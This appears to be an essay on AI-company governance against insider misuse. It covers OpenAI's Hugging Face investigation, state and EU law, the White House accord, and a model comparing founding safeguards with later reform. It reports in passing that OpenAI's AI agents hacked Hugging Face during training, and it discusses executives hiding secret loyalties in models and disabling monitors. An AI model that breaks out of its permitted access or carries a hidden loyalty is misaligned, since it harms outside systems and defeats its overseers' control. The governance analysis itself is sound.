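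OpenAI still decided what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside their scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators could state publicly whether it had removed anything important. They could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not why managers had missed the warnings.

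The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Much of this access would also help them look for a secret loyalty in a model. But outsiders get it only if the company invites them, and a chief executive who had ordered the loyalty would have no reason to invite them.

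### Anthropic's pause pledge and the embedded evaluators

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument for changing the pledge to pause. If only the most careful company stops, less careful ones may take the lead, and the pause may make nobody safer. A pledge that ignores competitors could also become so hard to keep that the company would break it anyway. But the company itself judged this argument, although the pledge existed to restrain it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could not veto the change. The trust's directors might have kept the pledge if they had already held the board majority that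 the trust was entitled to appoint.

Chief executive Dario Amodei made a broader promise on the day Anthropic listed in November. The Hindustan Times quotes him as saying the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. Investors can sue a listed company over misleading statements, but American courts usually treat such general assurances as too vague to support a claim.

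Between these two events, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could avoid some of the problems that Wijk and colleagues faced, because they would already be there when the first warning signs appeared. They would also get to know staff, who might say things they would not put in writing.

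The protection this gives depends on terms that the announcements left largely open. The company can dismiss its evaluators after an unwelcome report unless a contract prevents it, and the evaluators would also need permission to take their findings directly to the board. Anthropic could make its trust a party to the contract, and OpenAI could do the same with its nonprofit parent, so that management could not end the evaluators' access alone. The trust or nonprofit would then have a right to help decide whether access ends, rather than only the company's promise, and neither company would need to change its charter.

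### What state and European law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company decides what to promise in its framework and can change it later, provided it publishes any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

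SB 53 penalises companies for breaching their own published safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally and provides for stopping further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities. The new framework has no such provision and mostly concerns models released to outsiders, but it is the one that OpenAI can be penalised for breaching under SB 53. In OpenAI's defence, a company that faced penalties for missing its most ambitious goals might stop publishing them.

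SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders, but a chief executive can authorise a change. The statute defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage, so the definition might not cover a model that secretly helped one person gain political influence.

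SB 53's protection for employees may be its most useful check on a chief executive. A company may not punish staff responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except those the employee accuses. Directors can therefore learn of an accusation against the chief executive without relying on him to pass it on, a right no founding charter gave them.

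SB 53's protection might not have been enough at Larkspur, the fictional company whose chief executive secretly altered a model. The security employee with the crucial information might not have had a job that the law covers, though California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report suspected crimes. A quarterly report could also have arrived long after the altered model had begun training its successor.

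Legal protection also doesn't establish why a company dismissed someone. In October 2026, OpenAI was in a public dispute over the dismissal of safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissals, and that OpenAI responded with a public statement. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Employees who see such a dispute may hesitate to report a problem, even if the company had good reasons for the dismissals.

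New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's SB 53, including on internal use. It adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new state office to supervise developers. It lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labour law.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks by requiring developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. California passed laws in 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This process can exclude incompetent auditors, but a company that chooses its own auditor can still pick the most lenient one that qualifies. The audits will help against insider misuse only if the auditor can examine internal models and report to someone other than the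 chief executive.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order a company to withdraw one from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with a $1 million penalty in California.

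The Commission's power to withdraw a model is a decision right that no chief executive or founder can cancel. However, it applies only to models on the European market. European rules generally do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes, so an executive could keep such a model out of the Commission's reach. Since the same date, EU law has also protected workers who report breaches of the AI Act, which could help if someone in a European office saw evidence of misuse.

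If California wins its pending suit against OpenAI, the company's management could not reverse the judge's orders by rewriting a policy. Legislatures can weaken these laws, and Congress could override the state ones. But a chief executive who wanted that change would have to win it in public, which is much harder than editing an internal rule.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. The text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, says the committee must also ensure that the company fixes any problems.

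The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors. It also sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

The companies began to discuss implementation in December. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Even if they all meet these dates, the accord alone will not stop a company from later dismissing its auditor or dissolving its committee.

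The committee's effect would differ by company. OpenAI's nonprofit already has a safety committee that can halt releases, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. At Meta and SpaceX, the members would owe their seats to the founder whose orders they might need to question.

The accord could still have an indirect legal effect. If auditors report a serious problem to a board committee, its members can no longer claim they did not know about it. Directors of Delaware companies who knowingly ignore such a warning may breach their duty of loyalty. Shareholders rarely win these cases, but a written audit report would make one easier to prove.

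The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards. That may be legally risky, because antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company may find it legally safer to slow down alone, even though it would lose less ground if its competitors slowed down too.

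### Pressure from employees

In July 2026, AI company employees added to the pressure for slower development with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Executives soon used similar language. OpenAI wrote in August of "pacing capabilities when needed", and the title of Amodei's September essay used almost the same words as the letter. The letter may have made it easier for executives to argue publicly for restraint, but it is hard to say how much it contributed, because the attack on Hugging Face that July gave the companies a separate, strong reason to slow down.

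The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI put far more direct pressure on the board than a general request for slower development would, because it concerned a single decision that the board could reverse at once. Managers can more easily agree to a general request and then put off acting on it, since they can always argue that they are already moving carefully. Employees would probably have more influence if they named a particular training run they would refuse to work on.

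The letter gave employees no decision-making rights. While companies still depend on their work, employees could use their influence to ask for a lasting right, such as a contractual one that lets safety staff bring concerns directly to an outside body.

### Who can reverse each change

| Intervention | Trigger | Right or policy changed | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Competition | Policy removed | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |
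| OpenAI's training pauses | The Hugging Face attack, Astra's capabilities and the September incident | Policy | OpenAI's management, which has ended several pauses |
| OpenAI's monitoring and shutdown rules | The Hugging Face attack | Policy | OpenAI's management, unless the safety committee's unpublished powers cover them |
| METR and Redwood investigation | The Hugging Face attack | Temporary access, no lasting right | Nothing to reverse, but OpenAI can decline another |
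| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Employees' concern about the speed of development | Neither | Nothing to reverse |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Amodei's call to slow down | Policy, unless a contract makes it a right | Each company |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Safety concerns after AI agents hacked other companies | Policy | Each company |
| California's SB 53 | Concern about catastrophic risks | Rights: the state can penalise broken promises, and directors receive staff reports | California's legislature or Congress; companies can rewrite their own frameworks |
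| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Concern about catastrophic risks | Right: the state can demand incident reports and impose penalties | New York's legislature or Congress |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Concern about developers checking themselves | Legal duty to undergo independent audits | Illinois's legislature or Congress |
| EU enforcement, from August 2026 | A date set in the AI Act | Right: the Commission can order a model off the European market | EU legislators; EU courts can annul individual orders |

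## Founding design compared with later intervention

Managers can undo most of the changes AI companies made in 2026, which is a reason to secure lasting checks on insiders at founding. But founding terms disappear too, and a clause that survives may cover the wrong thing. To compare acting at founding with acting later, we need to estimate how likely a company is to adopt a provision, how likely the provision is to last, and how much it would help.

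### A formula and an invented example

The value of acting at a given moment can be written as

value = *a* × *s* × *e*,

where *a* is the chance that the company adopts the provision, *s* is the chance that it is still in force when an insider tries to misuse the company's AI, and *e* is the fraction of such attempts it would stop.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an adviser to a new company has a 50% chance of getting a safeguard into its charter. The safeguard has a 30% chance of lasting until someone needs it, and it would then stop 40% of attempts. On average, acting at founding would stop 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 6% of attempts.

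The adviser could instead wait for a crisis that makes people willing to change the rules. There is a 40% chance that such a crisis comes before the misuse does. If it does, there is a 30% chance that the company adopts the safeguard. The new rule has less time to disappear, so its chance of lasting is 80%, and it too would stop 40% of attempts. The expected share of attempts stopped by waiting is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.038.

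Founding wins here, but changing a single input can reverse the result.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which founding and waiting are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Founding: company adopts the safeguard | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Founding: safeguard lasts | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Founding: share of attempts stopped | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| Crisis: comes in time | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Crisis: company adopts the safeguard | 0.3 | 0.47 |
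| Crisis: safeguard lasts | 0.8 | None, since even 1.0 is too low |
| Crisis: share of attempts stopped | 0.4 | 0.63 |

The chance that a founding safeguard lasts depends heavily on what the safeguard does. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns lasted six years, while the nonprofit's right to choose directors is still in force. If the adviser picks a clause with a 60% chance of lasting, acting at founding is worth 0.12, about three times as much as waiting. If investors are sure to demand the clause's removal, acting at founding is worth almost nothing.

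It is much harder to estimate whether a crisis will come in time. The crisis has to be alarming enough to change minds without being the disaster itself. The attack on Hugging Face was such a warning about containing AI agents, but no comparable public scandal has yet revealed an executive secretly altering a model. Outside pressure often takes effect only after the harm. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue. Faster AI progress would also leave less time between a warning and the misuse itself.

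### The case for acting at founding

At founding, two or three founders and their lawyer can write a trust into the charter in a week because so few people have to agree. Ten years later, the same change may need the consent of the board, several classes of investors and a founder who has become used to control.

The money at stake is also small at founding. A clause that lowers a company's value by 1% costs its owners $100,000 if the company is worth $10 million, and $10 billion if it is worth $1 trillion. Founders who expect to succeed will take some of that later cost into account, but they must discount it by the large chance that the company fails. Investors who buy in after the clause is adopted can adjust the price they pay, so they have less reason to feel cheated than investors whose rights change after they have bought.

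Waiting also gives whoever is in control time to strengthen their position, and once they can block reforms, persuading everyone else may achieve nothing. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes a more general form of this problem, "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. His example is a world government, but a founder with ten years of guaranteed control could use that time to obtain another ten, as the founder of The Trade Desk did by extending his supervoting shares.

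### The case against relying on founding

Founders write the rules that will bind them. A founder who worries about abusing power may accept a strong trust, while one who wants power will probably refuse it. The calculation should therefore use the chance of adoption at companies whose leaders might misuse AI, which could be far below the average. If only one in ten of those companies would adopt the adviser's safeguard, acting at founding is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012, less than a third of the value of waiting. Usually nobody can impose a safeguard on a dangerous founder at founding. Such a founder would also resist one in a crisis, but by then courts, regulators or other shareholders may be able to impose it.

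Founders also do not know which powers will matter. OpenAI's first charter dealt with private gain and open-sourcing, and a clause about who may retrain an unreleased model would have been strange in 2015. The philosopher Toby Ord called this problem nearsightedness in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to deal with it. He thought specific research done decades early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

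Ord thought early work was especially valuable when it changed the direction of a larger effort, built lasting abilities or increased the resources available later, so he did not conclude that people should wait. Such work could be worth ten times as much if done early. Some tasks also have to start early because each stage depends on the one before, although he was least certain about this point. A reader added that early practical work teaches people things that no amount of planning would.

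This suggests that a charter should settle early who has the right to ask questions and choose directors, and leave the details of model training to people who will understand them better. A right to information is useful against many threats, including unforeseen ones, whereas a list of forbidden training methods could be out of date within a year.

Even a well-chosen clause may not survive the company's need for money. The adviser in the example can get a profit cap into the charter when no investor objects, but the next large investor can refuse to invest until the cap is removed. Founders who know this may win praise for agreeing to strict terms while sacrificing little, since they expect someone else to remove the terms later.

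### Before the founding or before the intelligence explosion

Most people who argue for early action on AI and power are not thinking mainly about when a company was founded. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* focuses on the period before AI systems that improve AI cause extremely rapid progress. It argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AGI arrives, are feasible only if people start working on them before then. By this standard, a check that OpenAI adopted in 2026, eleven years after its founding, could still be early.

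Tom Davidson made a similar argument about AI systems on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He wants developers to build systems that follow the law and company rules, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people instead of just obeying the chief executive. If these systems were in place before progress became very fast, they could help maintain a balance of power when humans could no longer keep up. This requirement doesn't have to be in a company's founding charter, but someone has to insist on it before a chief executive hands most of the company's work to AI.

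*Extreme power concentration*, written by Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is more cautious about acting quickly. Hadshar ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems. But she also thinks the field is so new, and bad plans so likely to backfire, that most people should for now keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, unless they are well placed to help. She warns that publicising how a small group could seize power might give someone ideas, and that some people may try to seize power first because they fear others are about to. People in authority might also remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

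Although the two organisations have different emphases, 80,000 Hours' concern is not independent support for Forethought's, because Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, also works at Forethought and co-wrote its report on AI-enabled coups. She first published the profile in April 2025 and updated it that December. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded the same month, she said that checks and balances developed over centuries for human speeds may not carry over to AI speeds. That is a reason to start early, though efforts should be chosen carefully because they could backfire.

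Ord would probably have put more weight on waiting to learn. But in 2014 he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. Twelve years have passed since then, and according to 80,000 Hours, several chief executives of AI companies now expect AGI within a few years. If they are roughly right, his reason for postponing specific work is much weaker.

Even someone very worried about lock-in can expect much to remain unsettled and later choices to matter. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, which would leave two thirds still open. The estimate concerns civilisation as a whole and has no direct bearing on any company's charter.

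Whether to set a part of a company's governance at founding or leave it for later depends on whether it becomes hard to change before people learn which options are good. Voting control quickly becomes hard to change, because whoever holds the votes must agree to any change. Monitoring and access can be changed for longer, and people are still learning a great deal about them. It makes sense to settle voting control early and keep revising the monitoring.

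### Early rights as a basis for later action

A founding clause can also make a new safeguard easier to obtain in a crisis. A trust with a right to information can produce evidence that a new rule is needed, and a regulator with authority over a charity can block a transaction unless one is adopted. If a surviving clause raises the chance of adoption in the adviser's crisis from 0.3 to 0.6, acting in the crisis is worth 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.077, more than the 0.06 from the founding clause by itself.

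OpenAI is the best example of a founding choice that shaped later intervention. Its founders gave control to a charity in 2015. They did not anticipate the 2025 recapitalisation, but their choice allowed two attorneys general to bargain over its terms.

Fried and Reiter, the law professors who studied Ben & Jerry's, treat the durability of such rights as a problem for investors. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises their complaint that investors provide the capital but do not have the final say on how to balance commercial and social aims. A summary of *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk* adds that the risk persists at OpenAI because the Foundation kept its veto rights after 2025. The durability they describe is somewhat encouraging, however, for anyone hoping to strengthen oversight of OpenAI.

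The figure of 0.077 overstates the value of early rights at founding because it assumes that the clause has already survived. When the adviser starts, the chance that the company adopts the clause and that it lasts is only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the clause survives, the help it might give in a crisis is worth another 0.038, so the expected gain at founding is 0.15 × 0.038, or about 0.006. This raises the value of founding action by a tenth. People at OpenAI and Anthropic, where early rights have already survived, have much more to gain from using them.

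The adviser could do better with a more modest clause. Suppose a right to information would stop only 10% of attempts by itself, but has an 80% chance of adoption and a 70% chance of lasting. Its direct value is 0.056. If it helps as much in a crisis as the stronger clause would, it adds another 0.56 × 0.038, or about 0.022. The total of 0.078 is higher than the stronger clause's 0.066. (These sums ignore attempts that both the old and the new safeguard would stop.)

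Early rights can also obstruct later reform. If the surviving clause gives a founder a veto, the chance of adoption in the crisis might fall from 0.3 to 0.1, and acting then would be worth only 0.013. A trust with permanent powers and passive trustees could do similar damage. People who want early rights to help later reformers therefore have to ask who will hold those rights by then and whether anyone can replace them.

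### What existing companies can still change

Appointments are the easiest place to start because they use existing powers. Anthropic's trust is meant to have five trustees, according to Financial Express, and had three in spring 2026. Any seat still empty could go to someone who knows how to test a model for secret loyalties. At OpenAI, the Foundation could replace four of its directors who also sit on the company's board with people who serve only the nonprofit. Directors who serve only the nonprofit would then hold a majority, and they could replace the company's board without any of its members having to vote for their own removal. However, the present directors would have to choose the new ones.

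A board can grant information rights by contract, without a shareholder vote. The most useful rights would give an outside body records of who changed a model's training, a list of people who may use unreleased models without safeguards, and immediate notice whenever someone switches off a monitor. 80,000 Hours thinks transparency and audits are less open to abuse than detailed studies of how to seize power, so these rights are also less likely to backfire.

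Hadshar raised one way in which audits could backfire. A well-intentioned company might hide a loyalty in its models so that it could disable them if a government used them to seize power, and an audit would remove this protection. The warning that checks on companies can strengthen governments is fair, but a hidden loyalty would work equally well for a badly intentioned chief executive. A company can instead openly train its models to refuse to take part in a coup.

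Successor rules determine who receives a controller's power when they die or leave. Zuckerberg or Musk could agree that their extra votes will end when they die or leave instead of passing to family. Founders may accept this more readily than a limit on themselves because they give up nothing while they are in charge, but this also means the rule offers no protection against the current founder.

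Anthropic has rules for after most of its founders have left, which it says in its filing are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Those rules do little about the years when only three or four founders remain. Founder LLC could require an independent person to replace each founder who leaves, so that control of its 50.1% vote would not pass to an ever smaller group.

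A sunset is harder to obtain because it would limit the founders themselves. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's seven founders share 50.1% of the total vote, and each has about 1.6% more through their own holdings. Together they have about 61%, so investors cannot pass a sunset over their opposition. A sunset may also come too late. If Anthropic adopted a seven-year limit at the end of 2026, the founders would keep control until the end of 2033, and AI may become capable enough for serious misuse well before then. A sunset that takes effect when the company automates most of its research would be better timed to the danger, but someone other than the founders would have to decide when that had happened.

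Employees could ask for a formal role while companies still need them. A Brookings essay suggests that AI researchers could press their leaders for an elected board representative or a works council, a body of employees that advises executives and can insist on being consulted. OpenAI's Foundation could appoint a director chosen by staff, and Anthropic's trust could do the same with one of its seats, without amending a charter. Such a director might hear of a suspicious order earlier than an outsider. The director would need protection from being fired as an employee, or they might be afraid to report it.

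### What new laboratories can do

A new laboratory can still write its charter with few people involved, but its safeguards matter for this kind of misuse only if it reaches the frontier. If its chance of doing so is *q*, the adviser's founding clause is worth 0.06 × *q*. At a 5% chance, the clause is worth 0.003, so the adviser would have to influence about 13 such laboratories to match the 0.038 from waiting for a crisis at one company already at the frontier. For a single new laboratory, the founding clause is worth more than waiting only if *q* is above about 64%.

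The chance that a new company will reach the frontier is hard to estimate. xAI was building frontier models within about two years of its founding in 2023, but it had the backing of one of the world's richest people, and counting only the successes would leave out the laboratories that ran out of money. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier.

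80,000 Hours says the number of frontier companies could grow quickly if progress came to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing used when a model answers a question. It also says the first company to automate AI research might gain a lead that nobody could close. In that case, a charter written for a new competitor would have no effect on who controlled the most powerful systems.

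The new laboratories most likely to succeed may also be the least likely to accept limits, because investors compete to back their founders. An adviser who wants to influence these laboratories will often deal with the founders who least need outside advice.

Any one laboratory is unlikely to reach the frontier, so lawyers could draft a standard trust provision and offer it to every laboratory. The provision would fix the size of the board, give the trust a vote on any merger that affects its rights, and make it easier to replace a passive trust than to abolish it. If a hundred laboratories adopted it and 2% of them reached the frontier, two frontier companies would have started with a tested design. The drafting would cost about the same for a hundred laboratories as for one. A flaw in the standard text would affect both companies, so the lawyers should include a way to correct it that requires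 the consent of both the trust and the board.

A new laboratory should also plan for being sold, since DeepMind's founders lost the power to set their own rules when Google bought all the shares. The charter could give the trust a vote on any sale of the company or its models, so that the trustees could ask the buyer for information rights before agreeing. This would deter some buyers, and the founders would have to accept that risk before they knew who the buyers were.

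Konwinski would prefer a research commons with enough resources to compete with the companies. It would need computing power on a similar scale, and whoever paid for that would want a say in how researchers used it. Before the first large donor or government arrived with conditions, its founders would have to decide who could remove its director and who could see what its most capable models were doing.
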